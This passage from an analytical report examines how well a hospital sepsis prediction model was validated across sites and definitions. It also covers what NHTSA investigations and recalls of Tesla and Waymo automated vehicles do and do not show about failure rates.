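The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new model was clearly better. But one hospital cannot adopt another's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

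The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable in such cases (last row of the table). If the model gives no useful warning for these patients, it detects about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan's threshold instead of 60 percent.

The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the count of misses leaves out any patient whom both the model and the staff overlooked. An alert could also prompt staff to place those orders, creating a case that the model appeared to have predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the new version of the model replaced the old. This makes a large new distortion unlikely, but the old version's alerts could already have had the same effect.

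#### Testing without showing the scores

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by using shadow mode. Their Boston hospital group, Mass General Brigham, ran the second version for five and a half months, covering 198,494 visits, without showing clinicians the scores. Across three definitions of sepsis, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC for the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, one threshold caught 82 percent of the cases, with a false-alarm rate of 19 percent and a median warning time of 3.4 hours.

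The AUROC under that definition was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher because it included 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily distinguish most of them from patients who did. The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

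The researchers calculated performance for each week and found no drift. To check their labels, they reviewed 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 labels were right, the error rate across all the records could still be as high as 8 percent. If they drew the sample from all visits, only about one of the 35 would have been a sepsis case, so the review provides almost no evidence about undetected sepsis.

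Retraining and local thresholds have therefore improved detection, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to show whether fewer patients die. Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second.

### Investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

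#### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. A monitor is meant to recognise when poor visibility impairs the system and to warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document for that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and describes the problem as the monitor failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information, including whether the system might fail to alert drivers in time to respond. The missing measurements are therefore the monitor's detection capability in glare, fog and similar conditions, and the time its warnings leave the driver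 to respond. The investigation has not yet established that the vehicles have a defect.

Tesla has updated the monitor, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. This doesn't establish a detection capability of 33 percent, because the list of crashes leaves out every occasion on which the monitor gave a warning and the driver took over safely. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample of failures, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 percent. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla may be under-reporting crashes, so some may also be missing from the list.

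#### Waymo's closed freeways and school buses

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driverless taxis because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed (Tuoi Tre News, *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis*, 2026). This had happened several times in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The recall shows that the software failed in this condition. Waymo may never have measured how often the software failed at closed ramps and lanes, or may have tested too few closures to notice, but both explanations are inferences.

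Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem and was still developing a fix. Restricting the ODD like this is crude but dependable, because a car can identify freeways from its map. A rule against entering closed lanes would have relied on the same recognition that had failed.

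A software fix needs its own evidence that it works. Waymo recalled cars in December 2025 because they drove past stopped school buses, and said that the corrected software had been fully deployed by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began to examine the fix in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the deployment date. The fix did not remove the problem, but it might still have reduced it. Suppose the cars made 10 errors at 1,000 stopped buses before the fix and 15 errors at 10,000 afterwards. Most of the errors would have come after the fix, although the failure rate had fallen from 1 percent to 0.15 percent. To judge the fix, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many they passed illegally.

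### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators write accident reports only when something goes wrong, so the reports cannot show how often poor characterisation does no harm. Suppose that in one year 2 of 200 fleets with poorly characterised systems have a fatal crash, as does 1 of 100 fleets with well-characterised systems. Two thirds of the crash reports would describe missing measurements, even though the risk per fleet would be the same in both groups. The real difference in risk may well be large, but we cannot measure it from crash reports alone.

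In hindsight, Uber should clearly have measured how its software handled people crossing away from a crosswalk before the Tempe crash. But this was one of many conditions the company could have tested, and a report on one crash does not show how many of the others also went unmeasured without leading to harm.

The sepsis studies are better evidence on this point because they include the patients for whom nothing went wrong. Researchers could therefore calculate a false-alarm rate and a detection capability, and compare both between hospitals. Vehicle regulators could calculate the same measures if operators reported incidents along with how often their cars encountered each condition, such as glare or a closed ramp.
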